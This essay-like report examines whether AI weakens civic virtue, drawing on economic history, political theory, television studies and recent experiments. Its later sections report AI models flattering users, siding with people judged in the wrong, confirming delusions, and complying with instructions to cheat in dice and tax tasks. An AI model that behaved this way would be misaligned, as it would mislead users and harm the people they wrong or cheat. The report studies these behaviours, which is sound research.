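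Adam Smith argued that trade could also make people honest. He told his students in Glasgow in the 1760s that the Dutch, the most commercial people in Europe, were the most faithful to their word, and that the reason was self-interest. A man who makes twenty contracts a day would lose more from a reputation for cheating than he could gain by cheating once. He thought ambassadors were less honest because their countries might deal with one another only two or three times a century.

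Suppose a shopkeeper makes a profit of *v* each time a customer visits, and after each visit she returns with probability *p*, provided he has not cheated her. Her future visits are then worth *pv*/(1 − *p*) to him on average, and honesty pays as long as he could gain less than that by cheating her. With a profit of £2 a visit and a 95 per cent chance of return, her future visits are worth £38, so he would lose money overall by cheating her for £30. If the chance of return falls to 90 per cent, they are worth only £18, and he would gain by cheating her for the same £30.

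AI could weaken this incentive. If machines do most of the work, people will have fewer dealings with anyone whose future cooperation they need. Trade would continue, but much of it would be between one person's software and another's. Software that checked every delivery and enforced every contract might make cheating very rare without making people more honest. That would be enough for the kind of order Kant thought even a nation of intelligent devils could maintain, but not for the gentle commerce thesis, which holds that trade improves people's character as well as their conduct.

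Defenders would have to show that people who no longer need each other for work will need each other for something else. Candidates include friendship, sport and the care of children. For example, a chess player who cheats soon has nobody to play with, however rich he is. But people can leave a chess club much more easily than a job, and someone with an AI opponent that never complains may not mind leaving.

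Even then, supporters of the thesis saw that commerce also did harm. Montesquieu noticed that people in thoroughly commercial countries charged money for the small favours that humanity requires. Smith warned in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a man who spent his life on a few simple operations would become "stupid and ignorant" and unable to judge his country's interests. He wanted public money to help pay for schools. His warning supports the optimists in one way, because people would lose least by giving jobs like these to machines.

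Patrick Deneen, a political theorist at Notre Dame, criticizes prosperity more broadly. According to a hostile account in The Argument, *The postliberal war on economics*, he thinks liberal societies have weakened family, religion and culture by putting individual autonomy and economic growth first. If so, a society made richer by AI would only continue the damage. The article's writer objects that this view is persuasive only while it stays abstract. That is a fair challenge, because growth has also paid for schools and churches. Critics should say which kinds of growth do the harm.

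### Amodei's hopes for democracy

The best-known recent argument that AI could help free societies is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, so he has a commercial interest in optimism about AI. But he is much less confident about politics than about medicine. He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI inherently favours democracy, and he expects it to improve propaganda and surveillance, which help dictators.

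His optimism depends on democracies taking the lead in AI. He wants them to secure the supply of computer chips, keep chips from hostile states, and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for support. If democracies led the world, he thinks AI might favour freedom everywhere. Healthier and better-educated people tend to be less drawn to authoritarian leaders. Dissidents could also carry an AI adviser more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, provided the government could not block it.

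Amodei also thinks AI could improve existing democracies. Laws contain vague phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", and the people who interpret them are often biased or inconsistent. Amodei believes AI is the first technology that can make such judgments in a repeatable way. It could watch for violations of people's rights and assist judges, though he would not replace judges with it. He also suggests using AI to help citizens reach agreement, which researchers have begun to test. And it could tell each person what the government owes them and help them claim it. A disabled woman who lost her benefit because she misread a form would have more reason to believe that the law treats her equally if an AI assistant got the benefit back.

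That would be a gain for ordered liberty, and traditionalists seldom give it enough weight. But repeatable judgments are not always fair. Louisiana denied Calvin Alexander a parole hearing because of a repeatable risk score. Mill would add that most of these improvements are things a government does *for* its citizens, and he granted that even a despot could do such things. Amodei would have to show that citizens would also get better at governing themselves. His idea of an AI Popović comes closest, but such an adviser can only plan a protest, and people would still have to attend despite their fear.

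Amodei finds it harder to say how people will make a living. He expects AI eventually to be so capable and cheap that the present economy stops making sense. He suggests that AI systems might run the economy and give people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding, by a standard ultimately derived from human values. He admits that this and his other suggestions have many possible problems. The arrangement resembles what Tocqueville warned about, because people who must please a benevolent distributor to get their income are not governing themselves.

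Amodei is more persuasive on whether life would still have meaning. He points out that hardly anyone is the best in the world at anything, and that people enjoy swimming or getting better at a video game without being paid. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. A traditionalist can agree and still ask whether relationships would stay as strong if people needed each other less.

The two sides also disagree about people who refuse AI. In what he calls the "opt-out problem", Amodei worries that those least able to make good decisions will reject the technologies that could help them decide better, though he does not think it ethical to force people to use them. Conti might see those who refuse as the ones who kept their own judgment.

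Amodei is less hopeful in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage" and says it is deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough for so much power. This comes close to the traditionalists' position, because a society that needs to be mature before it gets powerful AI cannot rely on that AI to make it mature.

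### Whether there is time to adjust

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that society will have decades to adjust. They call AI "normal technology", meaning that, like electricity or the internet, it may transform the world but people can remain in control of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from making useful products, and both from the slower process in which people, firms and laws adapt to those products. So even if AI methods improve rapidly, their effects on society can be slow.

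Electricity is their main example. Factories gained little from it for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Early figures for AI fit this pattern. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

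Time to adapt helps only if somebody notices the problem, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They describe social media as a case in which society adapted badly. When a self-driving car hits someone, the cause is fairly clear and the company's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms have done to people, so companies had little reason to change and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A gradual loss of judgment or patience would almost certainly resemble social media, where their account is least reassuring. They also say that if AI is a normal technology, erosion of trust and democratic backsliding matter far more than the catastrophes that worry Dung and Miller.

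They concede more in later replies to critics. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that AI companions and some of the harms of sycophancy, AI's tendency to flatter its users, took most observers by surprise. The wave of election manipulation that many had predicted, they add, had not come. They also accept that AI feels different from earlier technologies for a good reason. People who started using the internet in the 1990s had usually waited for computers to get cheaper and tried one at work first. Now a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use it, and declining has become "somewhat of an active choice."

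They still think people change their habits slowly. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users tried them on any given day. But they add that use rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. A traditionalist could instead conclude that a company can sometimes change what millions of people do by changing a default setting.

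The best traditionalist answer is that most of the barriers Narayanan and Kapoor describe are in hospitals, factories and government offices, while much of a person's character forms at home. A lonely fourteen-year-old can start confiding in an AI companion tonight, before any institution changes. The institutions that might help him are also slow. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that American air traffic control still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century, and a school system that slow would protect few pupils. To answer Boyd, they would have to show that private habits change as slowly as business practices. Even that might not be enough, because the harm Boyd fears comes from ten years of small decisions. The interviewer Yascha Mounk raised a similar doubt in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, suggesting that a change on the scale of electricity is "pretty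 abnormal" even if it takes decades.

The pace of AI in 2026 gives some reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overcome the limits this view relies on. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of those limits are outside the AI, in laws, customs and the time that real-world experiments take, so a better design cannot remove them. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

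Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This is one company's own count, and more code does not necessarily mean better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position, and in *At a glance* they list an August 2026 essay arguing that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research on AI. They are right that faster progress in AI does not by itself refute their theory that society adopts it slowly. But faster progress does give people more decisions each year about what to hand over to AI, while schools and legislatures work no faster than before.

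### The state as guardian of character

Even if the traditionalists are right about AI, classical liberals fear that a government with the job of protecting citizens' character would become the tutelary power that Tocqueville described. In *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, McGarry (2026) applies Tocqueville's warning to a white paper in which OpenAI called for a larger safety net, new regulation and a democratic process to decide which values should guide AI. McGarry objects that such a process gives power to whichever officials hold office rather than expressing what "we" want, and that those officials have their own interests and can force everyone else to obey.

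McGarry's evidence is a dispute from February 2026 over Anthropic's objection to the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department could have ended the contract and found another supplier, but it declared the company a risk to the national security supply chain. McGarry considers this an attempt to ruin the company. He thinks a company that can stand up to the government serves the same purpose as the associations Tocqueville admired, which protected citizens too weak to resist alone.

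The dispute is a good reason not to give a government power over what AI may teach. An agency responsible for keeping chatbots from corrupting people would have to choose which virtues to protect, and its choices might change after every election. But McGarry says little about whether AI itself makes people dependent. Tocqueville feared an industrial aristocracy as well as an overbearing state, and a company powerful enough to resist Washington may also be powerful enough to manage its customers. McGarry would have to show that competition prevents this.

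Dean Ball has the same fear of government but takes the dangers of AI more seriously. In his essay *Before Leviathan Wakes* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), he calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity", and in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he doubts that governments can make the spread of AI wholly beneficial. He opposes almost all AI regulation, according to Compact, yet he joined a former Biden adviser in calling for guardrails against catastrophic risks, and some former allies denounced him as a traitor to the cause.

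Compact asked how a classical liberal could be attracted to AI that performs the work of the state, when some people in the industry expect it to produce a single world authority. Ball replied that he thinks a world authority is unlikely and that the Industrial Revolution is the best precedent. He said that much of it was "done to people rather than by them" and that it turned out for the better, but that he would not call a reasonable person of the time crazy for opposing it. A traditionalist could add that the people who judge it a success descend from those who adapted, and that industrial society shaped their idea of success, though few of them would give up antibiotics to return to preindustrial village life.

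An anonymous prizewinner in a Cosmos Institute essay contest expects, like Conti, that AI will leave the state with less need of capable citizens and so with less reason to form them. The writer argues that smaller groups will still need capable members, as a chess club needs players and a monastery needs novices. The state should therefore leave the forming of citizens to such groups, stop any one of them from absorbing the rest, and shield them from too much official scrutiny. This respects the liberal fear better than having the state teach virtue would. But groups that officials cannot monitor sometimes mistreat their members, and a state that no longer needs capable citizens has little reason to protect the groups that form them.

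In *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking*, Jensen and Reynolds propose that civil society groups help test the AI agents that governments use for important decisions. This fits Tocqueville's idea that people learn to govern themselves by managing something together, though experts would probably do much of the testing.

The traditionalists' best answer to the liberal objection is that no government can avoid influencing character. Public schools already teach children how to behave, and a law that lets companies sell AI companions to children influences their character as surely as a law that forbids it. Böckenförde thought a state could encourage the conditions in which virtue grows but could not command virtue itself. On that view, limiting AI companions for children is easy to defend, because even most liberals accept that children need guardians, but taking Max away from Celeste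 is much harder to defend.

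## Whether earlier technologies weakened civic life

Long before chatbots, people argued over whether a free society can replace the virtues it uses up, first in debates about markets and later in debates about television. Economists have measured some of the effects of television and the internet on civic life, so there is evidence on whether a technology can work as intended and still damage civic character.

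### Markets that use up their morals

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982) traces the older debate over how commerce affects morals. He contrasts the view that commerce makes people gentle and honest with what he calls the *self-destruction thesis*, which holds that capitalism undermines the moral foundations that any society needs, including a capitalist one.

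The British economist Fred Hirsch gave the thesis its best-known modern form in 1976. A market works well only if most traders tell the truth and keep their word even when cheating would pay. According to Hirsch, people got these habits largely from religion and from communities older than capitalism. The market then rewards people for pursuing their own advantage and moves them to places where nobody knows them. This weakens the old habits and makes the economy harder to run. Hirsch added that to manage such an economy, governments need officials who care about the general interest, and that a system built on self-interest cannot produce them.

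Hirsch's argument has the same form as the argument about technically successful AI. In his account, a market can work properly, with full shops and fair prices, while the honesty it depends on declines.

Hirschman was sceptical of the thesis, partly because of its history. Conservatives in England were already complaining in the 1730s that commerce was corroding older values. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that capitalism encourages a critical spirit which would lead people to attack private property, as they had already attacked kings and popes. Thirty years of growth and political stability followed in the West, and people almost forgot the idea until things went badly again in the 1970s. Hirschman also objected that Schumpeter overlooked reforms in capitalist countries, such as factory laws and social security, that had helped to preserve the system.

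Hirschman concluded that both sides were probably right. Trading teaches people to trust strangers but also to be calculating, so the moral basis of a market society is "constantly depleted and replenished at the same time". The losses can exceed the gains, but anyone who predicts a crisis has to say what special circumstances would cause that. Hirschman suspected that social critics resist this conclusion because, if they accepted it, they could no longer call an outcome inevitable.

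Conti's essay is open to that criticism, since he is confident that people will become less virtuous and says little about what might replenish virtue. But Hirschman also observed, in a point that helps Conti, that trade creates ties between people only because real markets fall short of the economists' ideal. In an ideal market, with perfect information and countless anonymous traders, nobody needs to bargain or get to know anyone. A woman buying a used van has to meet the seller, ask awkward questions and decide whether she believes him. Software that found the best van and reliably assessed its engine would make the market more efficient and give her less reason to meet him. If much of virtue's replenishment happens in such encounters, AI could reduce it by making markets work better.

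### A fine for late parents

A well-known experiment on how prices affect morals took place in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four o'clock, but some parents came late, so a teacher had to wait with their children. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) report introducing a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came more than ten minutes late had to pay ten shekels per child, a little under three dollars.

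Before the fine, the six centres averaged eight late pick-ups a week each. They averaged about sixteen while it was in force and nearly nineteen in the four weeks after they dropped it. The four centres that never charged a fine had no such rise.

One explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw lateness. Before it, they thought the waiting teacher was doing them a favour that they shouldn't abuse. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked, and they still saw it as a service after the fine was removed. The other explanation is about the penalties parents expected, not their conscience. The contract didn't mention lateness, so they may have feared that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling the child. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was ten shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini said that they could not refute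 either explanation, but only the first supports Hirsch.

Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment at ten centres in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). At the economist Ariel Rubinstein's suggestion, they got the managers' permission for him to phone and ask about it. Lateness rose again under the fine and rose further after it ended. This time they had records for each family, and the families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness most. That suggests the fine mainly made parents who were already lax about the rules feel freer to come late, and did less to corrupt the considerate ones.

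A French town got the opposite result. Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its thirty-two after-school centres in January 2013, and Deschamps and Pénin found in *La construction d'une sanction* (2014) that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents first and explained that lateness was unfair to the staff. It charged richer families more, raised the fine for longer delays, and could exclude a child as a last resort. All the centres changed at once, so nobody can tell which of these features reduced lateness. If parents came on time because the town had explained why lateness was unfair, then a penalty can strengthen a moral norm when people understand the reason for it. But the threat of exclusion may have been the cause instead, which would fit the explanation from fear.

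The Haifa fine is also an imperfect match for the argument about AI that works as intended, because it was meant to reduce lateness and instead increased it. A closer match would be a fine that made every parent punctual while they stopped caring whether the teacher got home for dinner. The experimenters didn't measure whether parents' concern for the teachers changed.

### Entertainment television in Italy

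Television is a better test, because it gave broadcasters and viewers what they wanted. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi, later Italy's prime minister, built a commercial network, Mediaset, that showed soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and sport. The state broadcaster, RAI, mostly showed news, educational programmes and political talk. Mediaset had no news programmes until 1991, so researchers can use the years before then to study the effect of entertainment alone.

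The network reached some towns before others, largely by accident, because it had taken over its transmitters from small local stations and hills blocked the signal in some places. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (working paper 2017, journal article 2019), Durante, Pinotti and Tesei calculated how strong the signal was in each Italian municipality in 1985 and how strong it would have been without hills. They then compared places in the same small area that would have had equally strong signals on flat ground. This let them attribute the remaining difference in signal to the shape of the land, which has no obvious connection with politics.

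Where Mediaset's signal was stronger by one standard deviation, Berlusconi's party got 0.85 percentage points more of the vote in 1994, when he first ran. The difference lasted through five elections, until 2008. By 2013 it had gone, and the same places favoured the Five Star Movement, a party led by a former comedian with quite different policies. These effects lasted even though the difference in viewing was small. Nearly everyone in Italy could watch Mediaset by 1990, and the places that received it early had, on average, only about three years' head start.

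The findings about individuals are more relevant to civic character than votes for Berlusconi, which are not in themselves evidence of weak character. Among people who were under ten in 1985, those with a stronger signal grew up to be about 13 percentage points less likely to say they were interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to any association, such as a party, a union or a volunteer group. On standard tests taken as adults in 2012, they scored about 0.25 standard deviations lower in numeracy and 0.2 standard deviations lower in literacy. People between ten and fifty-four in 1985 showed little or no change. Those over fifty-five became much more likely to vote for Berlusconi, but probably because they had grown attached to his channels and later watched the news there, which favoured him.

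The contrast between children and adults is what Ess's idea of "no-skilling" would predict. The adults kept the habits they already had, while some of the children never acquired them. Durante and colleagues suggest that television took time the children would otherwise have spent reading or doing things with other people. In the American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019), Durante also blames the simple language of the programmes, which he thinks made viewers more receptive to politicians who talked the same way.

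This is probably the best evidence that a technology can please its users and still weaken civic character, but it has limits. The estimates are imprecise. The fall in membership of associations, for example, could plausibly be anything from under one point to nearly twenty. Early exposure did not reduce election turnout. The harm also seems to have come more from the kind of programme than from television itself, since other research that Durante and colleagues cite found that educational programmes helped children's minds.

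### Fewer meetings, same government

The Italian study shows people withdrawing from civic life but doesn't show whether they were governed worse as a result. Benjamin Olken examined both questions in Indonesia in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009). Social capital is the trust and ties that help people act together. Like the Italian researchers, Olken made use of mountains, comparing villages where the terrain allowed better or worse reception. He also used the uneven arrival of private television channels across the country.

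Villagers with better reception spent more time on television and radio, took part in fewer social organisations and said they trusted other people less. Olken found especially large effects on local government activities and on informal savings groups, in which neighbours pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it. These groups rely on members to keep paying in after they have received the pot, so they require trust and give people practice in it.

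Yet Olken found no evidence that the villages with better reception were governed worse. He found no effect on discussion at village meetings or on corruption in a road-building project. Fewer people came to the meetings about the roads, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), but just as many were likely to speak, and they discussed the same number of problems. The people who stayed at home may have been those who would not have spoken anyway.

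This result challenges critics of AI more than the others do, because they usually assume that a free society's institutions decline when its citizens withdraw. Here the institutions did not decline even though citizens partly withdrew. But one village road is a narrow test, and habits might take longer than the study period to affect how a village is run. The project also had money from the World Bank, which has its own reasons to care how that money is spent. Olken pointed out that television might improve higher levels of government by exposing officials to public view, and that this could matter more than a few extra people at a meeting.

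Mill would not have found the result reassuring. On his view, a villager who stayed home to watch a soap opera lost something even if the road was excellent. But this is a different claim, because harm to the villager's own development, though real, does not yet threaten anyone's liberty.

### Broadband and robots

Later technologies have raised similar concerns. In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*, Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022) followed people in Britain over time and concluded that faster internet reduced their civic engagement. They used differences in speed created by the old telephone network. Early broadband ran over telephone lines and slowed with distance from the local exchange, which engineers had placed decades before anyone thought of the internet, so two households a few streets apart could have very different connections.

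The British result makes it harder to argue that television did harm only because its viewers were passive, since the internet lets people talk back, organise and join groups. But surveys designed before the internet cover meetings and memberships, and may miss some of what replaced them. For example, they may record that somebody left a residents' association but not that they started running an online group about the same streets, a change that does not obviously make them a worse citizen.

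In *Exposure to Automation Explains Religious Declines* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues found that religion had declined faster in countries and American metropolitan areas with more robots and AI, and that workers more exposed to these technologies tended to become less religious. They suggest that people turn to religion partly for help with practical problems, and need it less when machines seem able to solve them.

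If that is right, automation can weaken a source of moral teaching without anybody attacking it. This is much closer to Böckenförde's concern about the preconditions of a liberal state than the television studies are. But most of this evidence is correlational. Places that adopt robots early differ from other places in many ways, and researchers can control only for the differences they think of and can measure. A decline in religion also does not show a decline in morals. Denmark and Sweden are among the world's least religious countries, and people there report some of the highest levels of trust in strangers.

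### Cable television and Indian women

A technology can also change a community's morals in ways most readers will welcome. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed households in rural India in the early 2000s, while cable television was reaching some of their villages. After it arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband could be justified in beating his wife. They also expressed a weaker preference for sons, reported more say in decisions at home, and had fewer children. Popular programmes often showed city women who had jobs and went out without asking permission, and village women may have begun to see such a life as possible for themselves.

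The attitudes are self-reported, and some women might have learned from television which answers an educated interviewer would like to hear. The fall in births is harder to explain this way.

A traditionalist might fear exactly this kind of change, since distant companies altered in a few years what families had taught for generations. But most traditionalists would surely agree that losing a custom of wife-beating didn't damage those villages, and Burke's followers can say that they defend inherited restraint, not every inherited custom. If so, weakening a tradition is not a harm in itself, and critics have to judge which traditions deserve to last before they can assess the damage. Boyd tries to leave that judgment to his readers, which is difficult to do consistently.

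The Indian and Italian results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. The same programme could persuade a woman that nobody has the right to hit her and also keep her at home on the night her savings group meets. Hirschman's picture of income and expenses fits this well, but the gain and the loss have no common unit, so no survey can establish how many missed meetings would cancel out one fewer beating.

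### Why alarm is weak evidence

People have feared nearly every new medium. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben cites a doctor who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Hardly anyone now worries about children and radio. Orben describes a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed by a new technology, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start over instead of building on earlier research, so that by the time good evidence arrives, the public is worried about something else.

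People seem to feel uneasy about most new media, so alarm alone deserves little weight. If parents were going to fear chatbots whether or not chatbots were harmful, their fear is almost no evidence either way. This also weakens Boyd's use of unease as a reason to stop and think.

Still, the fears behind a panic can be correct. Many people in the 1980s thought that children who watched silly television would grow up less informed and less engaged, and the Italian evidence suggests they were right about some children. Orben's history is therefore more useful as a criticism of how societies study technology than as evidence that the technologies were harmless.

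Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert make a broader challenge in *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023). They collected decades of surveys from dozens of countries and found that people everywhere say morals are getting worse, and have said so for as long as pollsters have asked. But their answers about the present, such as whether the people around them were helpful or had treated them with respect the day before, hardly changed over the years. If people had been getting steadily worse, those answers should have got worse too.

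Mastroianni and Gilbert think two ordinary biases explain the illusion of moral decline. People hear more about others' bad conduct than about their good conduct, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also tend to lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. Together, these biases could lead people in any period to believe that morals had declined, even if they had not.

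This gives reason to doubt that AI will continue a long moral decline, because the decline may never have happened. But the surveys have an important weakness, which is that people judge their neighbours by the standards of their own time. If standards slip along with conduct, each generation could rate its contemporaries the same while behaving worse. Ratings could also stay the same if conduct improved and people came to expect more.

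The questions also concern everyday decency more than civic character. A country under Tocqueville's mild despotism could be full of kind, respectful people who never attend a meeting or form a political opinion of their own, and these surveys would show no decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert's work is therefore stronger evidence against Conti's concern about "less virtuous people" than against his fear that citizens will stop judging for themselves. Even on virtue, a false alarm about the last seventy years doesn't prove that there will be no decline in the next seventy.

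### From broadcasts to AI

The television studies make the second and third premises of the argument about AI more plausible. People can willingly adopt a technology, use it as its makers intend, and take less part in civic life as a result. Children seem to be more at risk than adults. Evidence from the Indonesian villages shows that institutions can cope with some decline in participation, and evidence from the Indian villages shows that some of what a technology weakens may not be worth keeping.

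But AI may not harm civic life in the way television did. Television seems to have harmed it mainly by taking up people's evenings. A villager who missed a meeting to watch a soap opera still had to decide for herself how to answer her sister or whether to trust the headman. AI can make such decisions for her, and may save her time by doing so. An assistant that deals with her tax form in five minutes leaves her free to go to the meeting. In its effect on people's free time, AI could be better for civic life than television was, provided that people don't spend the time they save with another machine.

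Unlike television, though, AI can take over people's judgments. A broadcast gives all its viewers the same advice, which neighbours can argue about the next day, whereas a chatbot advises each person privately about their own case and replies to their objections. It might also encourage someone who never leaves the house to go out. We can't tell from studies of television which of these effects will be larger.

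AI can also act for people, which would make some kinds of damage harder to detect. Olken could reasonably be reassured by meetings where as many people spoke and as many problems came up as before. If each villager instead sent an AI assistant to speak for them, the meetings would be full, every problem would be raised, and the road might be better than ever. The village would do well on Olken's measures, even though none of its residents had practised governing it.

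Researchers will also find AI harder to study than television. They could measure the effects of Mediaset only because hills kept its signal out of some towns for a few years, and the effects of broadband only because some houses were far from the exchange. Chatbots reached most of the world at about the same time, through phones that people already owned. Early users chose to adopt them and probably already differed from everyone else. Even when researchers could compare towns with and without the signal, the evidence on television came slowly. Italians who could watch Mediaset as children in 1985 took their numeracy and literacy tests twenty-seven years later.

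## Whether using AI changes moral judgment and conduct

Researchers have gathered evidence about AI users faster than they did about television viewers, because they can randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, or to use different kinds of chatbot, and compare them within days. They have tested whether AI makes people cheat, refuse to apologise, see less of their friends or give up on hard problems, and whether it can make them more reasonable. Most of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a month. They provide good evidence about what people do in a particular situation but much weaker evidence about their character.

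### Cheating through a machine

The most careful work on honesty uses a dice game. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues showed 597 Americans ten die rolls on a screen and paid them according to what they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. The true rolls added up to 35, so a participant who reported ten sixes gained 25 cents by lying.

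Of the people who reported their own die rolls, 95 per cent were honest. The rest had to let a simple program report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each face of the die, and about 75 per cent of them asked for honest reports. Others picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, and about half picked the honest set. A third group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15 per cent of them chose full accuracy. In a second experiment with 801 people, participants could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and they cheated at nearly the same rates as the people in the first experiment who had to use it.

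Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to see themselves as liars. A woman who reports a two as a six knows she is lying, and most people won't do that for a few cents. She has to spell out the same lie if she writes a rule that turns twos into sixes. If she turns a dial towards profit, she gets the false report without asking for it in words, and she can tell herself that the program decided how to make the money. But vagueness doesn't fully explain the results, because honesty also fell, from 95 to 75 per cent, among people who wrote rules and had no such excuse. The researchers had not expected this fall.

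The stakes were tiny, and only the researchers lost anything. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so leaving it near the middle counted as partial cheating. The findings held when the team measured how much the reported numbers exceeded the true ones. But a person who turns a dial marked "profit" in a game that pays for profit may think she is playing as intended.

Most people instruct AI in ordinary language, so the team also had 390 people write instructions for a human agent and for a machine. By their own account, they asked for cheating about a quarter of the time, with little difference between human and machine agents. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, even though they earned money by following instructions. Three of the four AI models complied 98 per cent of the time, and the fourth, Llama 3.3, complied 79 per cent of the time.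 When the task was to declare income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied less often, but still usually did. An explicit ban at the end of each request reduced their cheating most, while a general reminder about fairness had little effect on the three newer models. All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often.

AI that follows instructions can increase wrongdoing even if using it corrupts nobody. A landlord who wants to cheat his tenants needs somebody to write the false letters, and some clerks will refuse. If a machine writes them, there is more cheating, although neither the landlord nor the clerks have become less honest. AI can therefore weaken a society's moral resources by leaving honest people out of the work. The argument at the start of this report omits this possibility.

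Honest people also discourage cheating by checking on others. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) found that when the rules were unclear, people cheated by smaller amounts if a human took part in the checking than if a machine did it alone. If a tax office automated its audits, it might catch more suspicious returns, but taxpayers might also misreport larger amounts.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* contains a result more reassuring than its title suggests. Some participants faced an AI because another player had handed it the decision, and others faced one by chance. The first group scored 0.53 on an index of generosity and the second 0.55, a difference too small to be meaningful. People apparently don't punish others for using AI by being less generous. The comparison doesn't test whether people become less generous when they hand their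 own decisions to an AI.

### Flattery and apologies

The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports an example of AI sycophancy in which someone hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the park's lack of bins unfortunate.

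*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes a test of eleven AI models on two thousand posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided in every case that the writer had behaved badly, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

The team then tested how such replies affect people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, those whose model endorsed them felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were between one and a half and three times as large in the other two experiments,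 where people imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, about 75 per cent of those whose model had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose model had endorsed them.

Telling people that the advice came from a machine made them trust it less, but it influenced them just as much. A cold, machine-like tone didn't change its influence either, so labels and a blander tone are unlikely to help. People rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to come back. Such a product is technically successful, but it harms someone outside the conversation, such as a sister still waiting for an apology.

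The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with disapproval. A woman who quarrels with her sister and talks to nobody might be as stubborn as one who talks to the flattering model. If so, the disapproving model made people less stubborn and flattery had no effect. They left out a neutral model because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. It's also unclear whether more apology is always better. In the real quarrels nobody knew who was at fault, and some people apologise far too much, often to partners who mistreat them.

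*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) fills part of this gap. It reports five studies with a total of 3,075 participants, including one that assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and followed them over time. The harm it found was to how people feel about dealing with each other. Someone who finds his friends tiring may still help one of them move house, so the next step is to measure whether people help their friends less.

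### How often people hand over their judgment

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined how people use AI when they aren't doing so at a researcher's request, as they would be in an experiment. The researchers used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without showing anyone the conversations themselves. They looked for cases in which a chatbot might lead its user to believe something false, adopt a moral judgment that wasn't really the user's own, or act against the user's values.

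Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe cases in which users handed over moral judgments or decisions were rarer. Moderate and severe cases together reached about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but stayed below 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. Some users asked for word-for-word messages to send a partner and how many hours to wait before replying. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, there were signs that someone had acted on the AI's words against their own values, and some of these people later complained that "it wasn't me".

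Although these events are rare, the researchers calculate that a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the most common kind daily.

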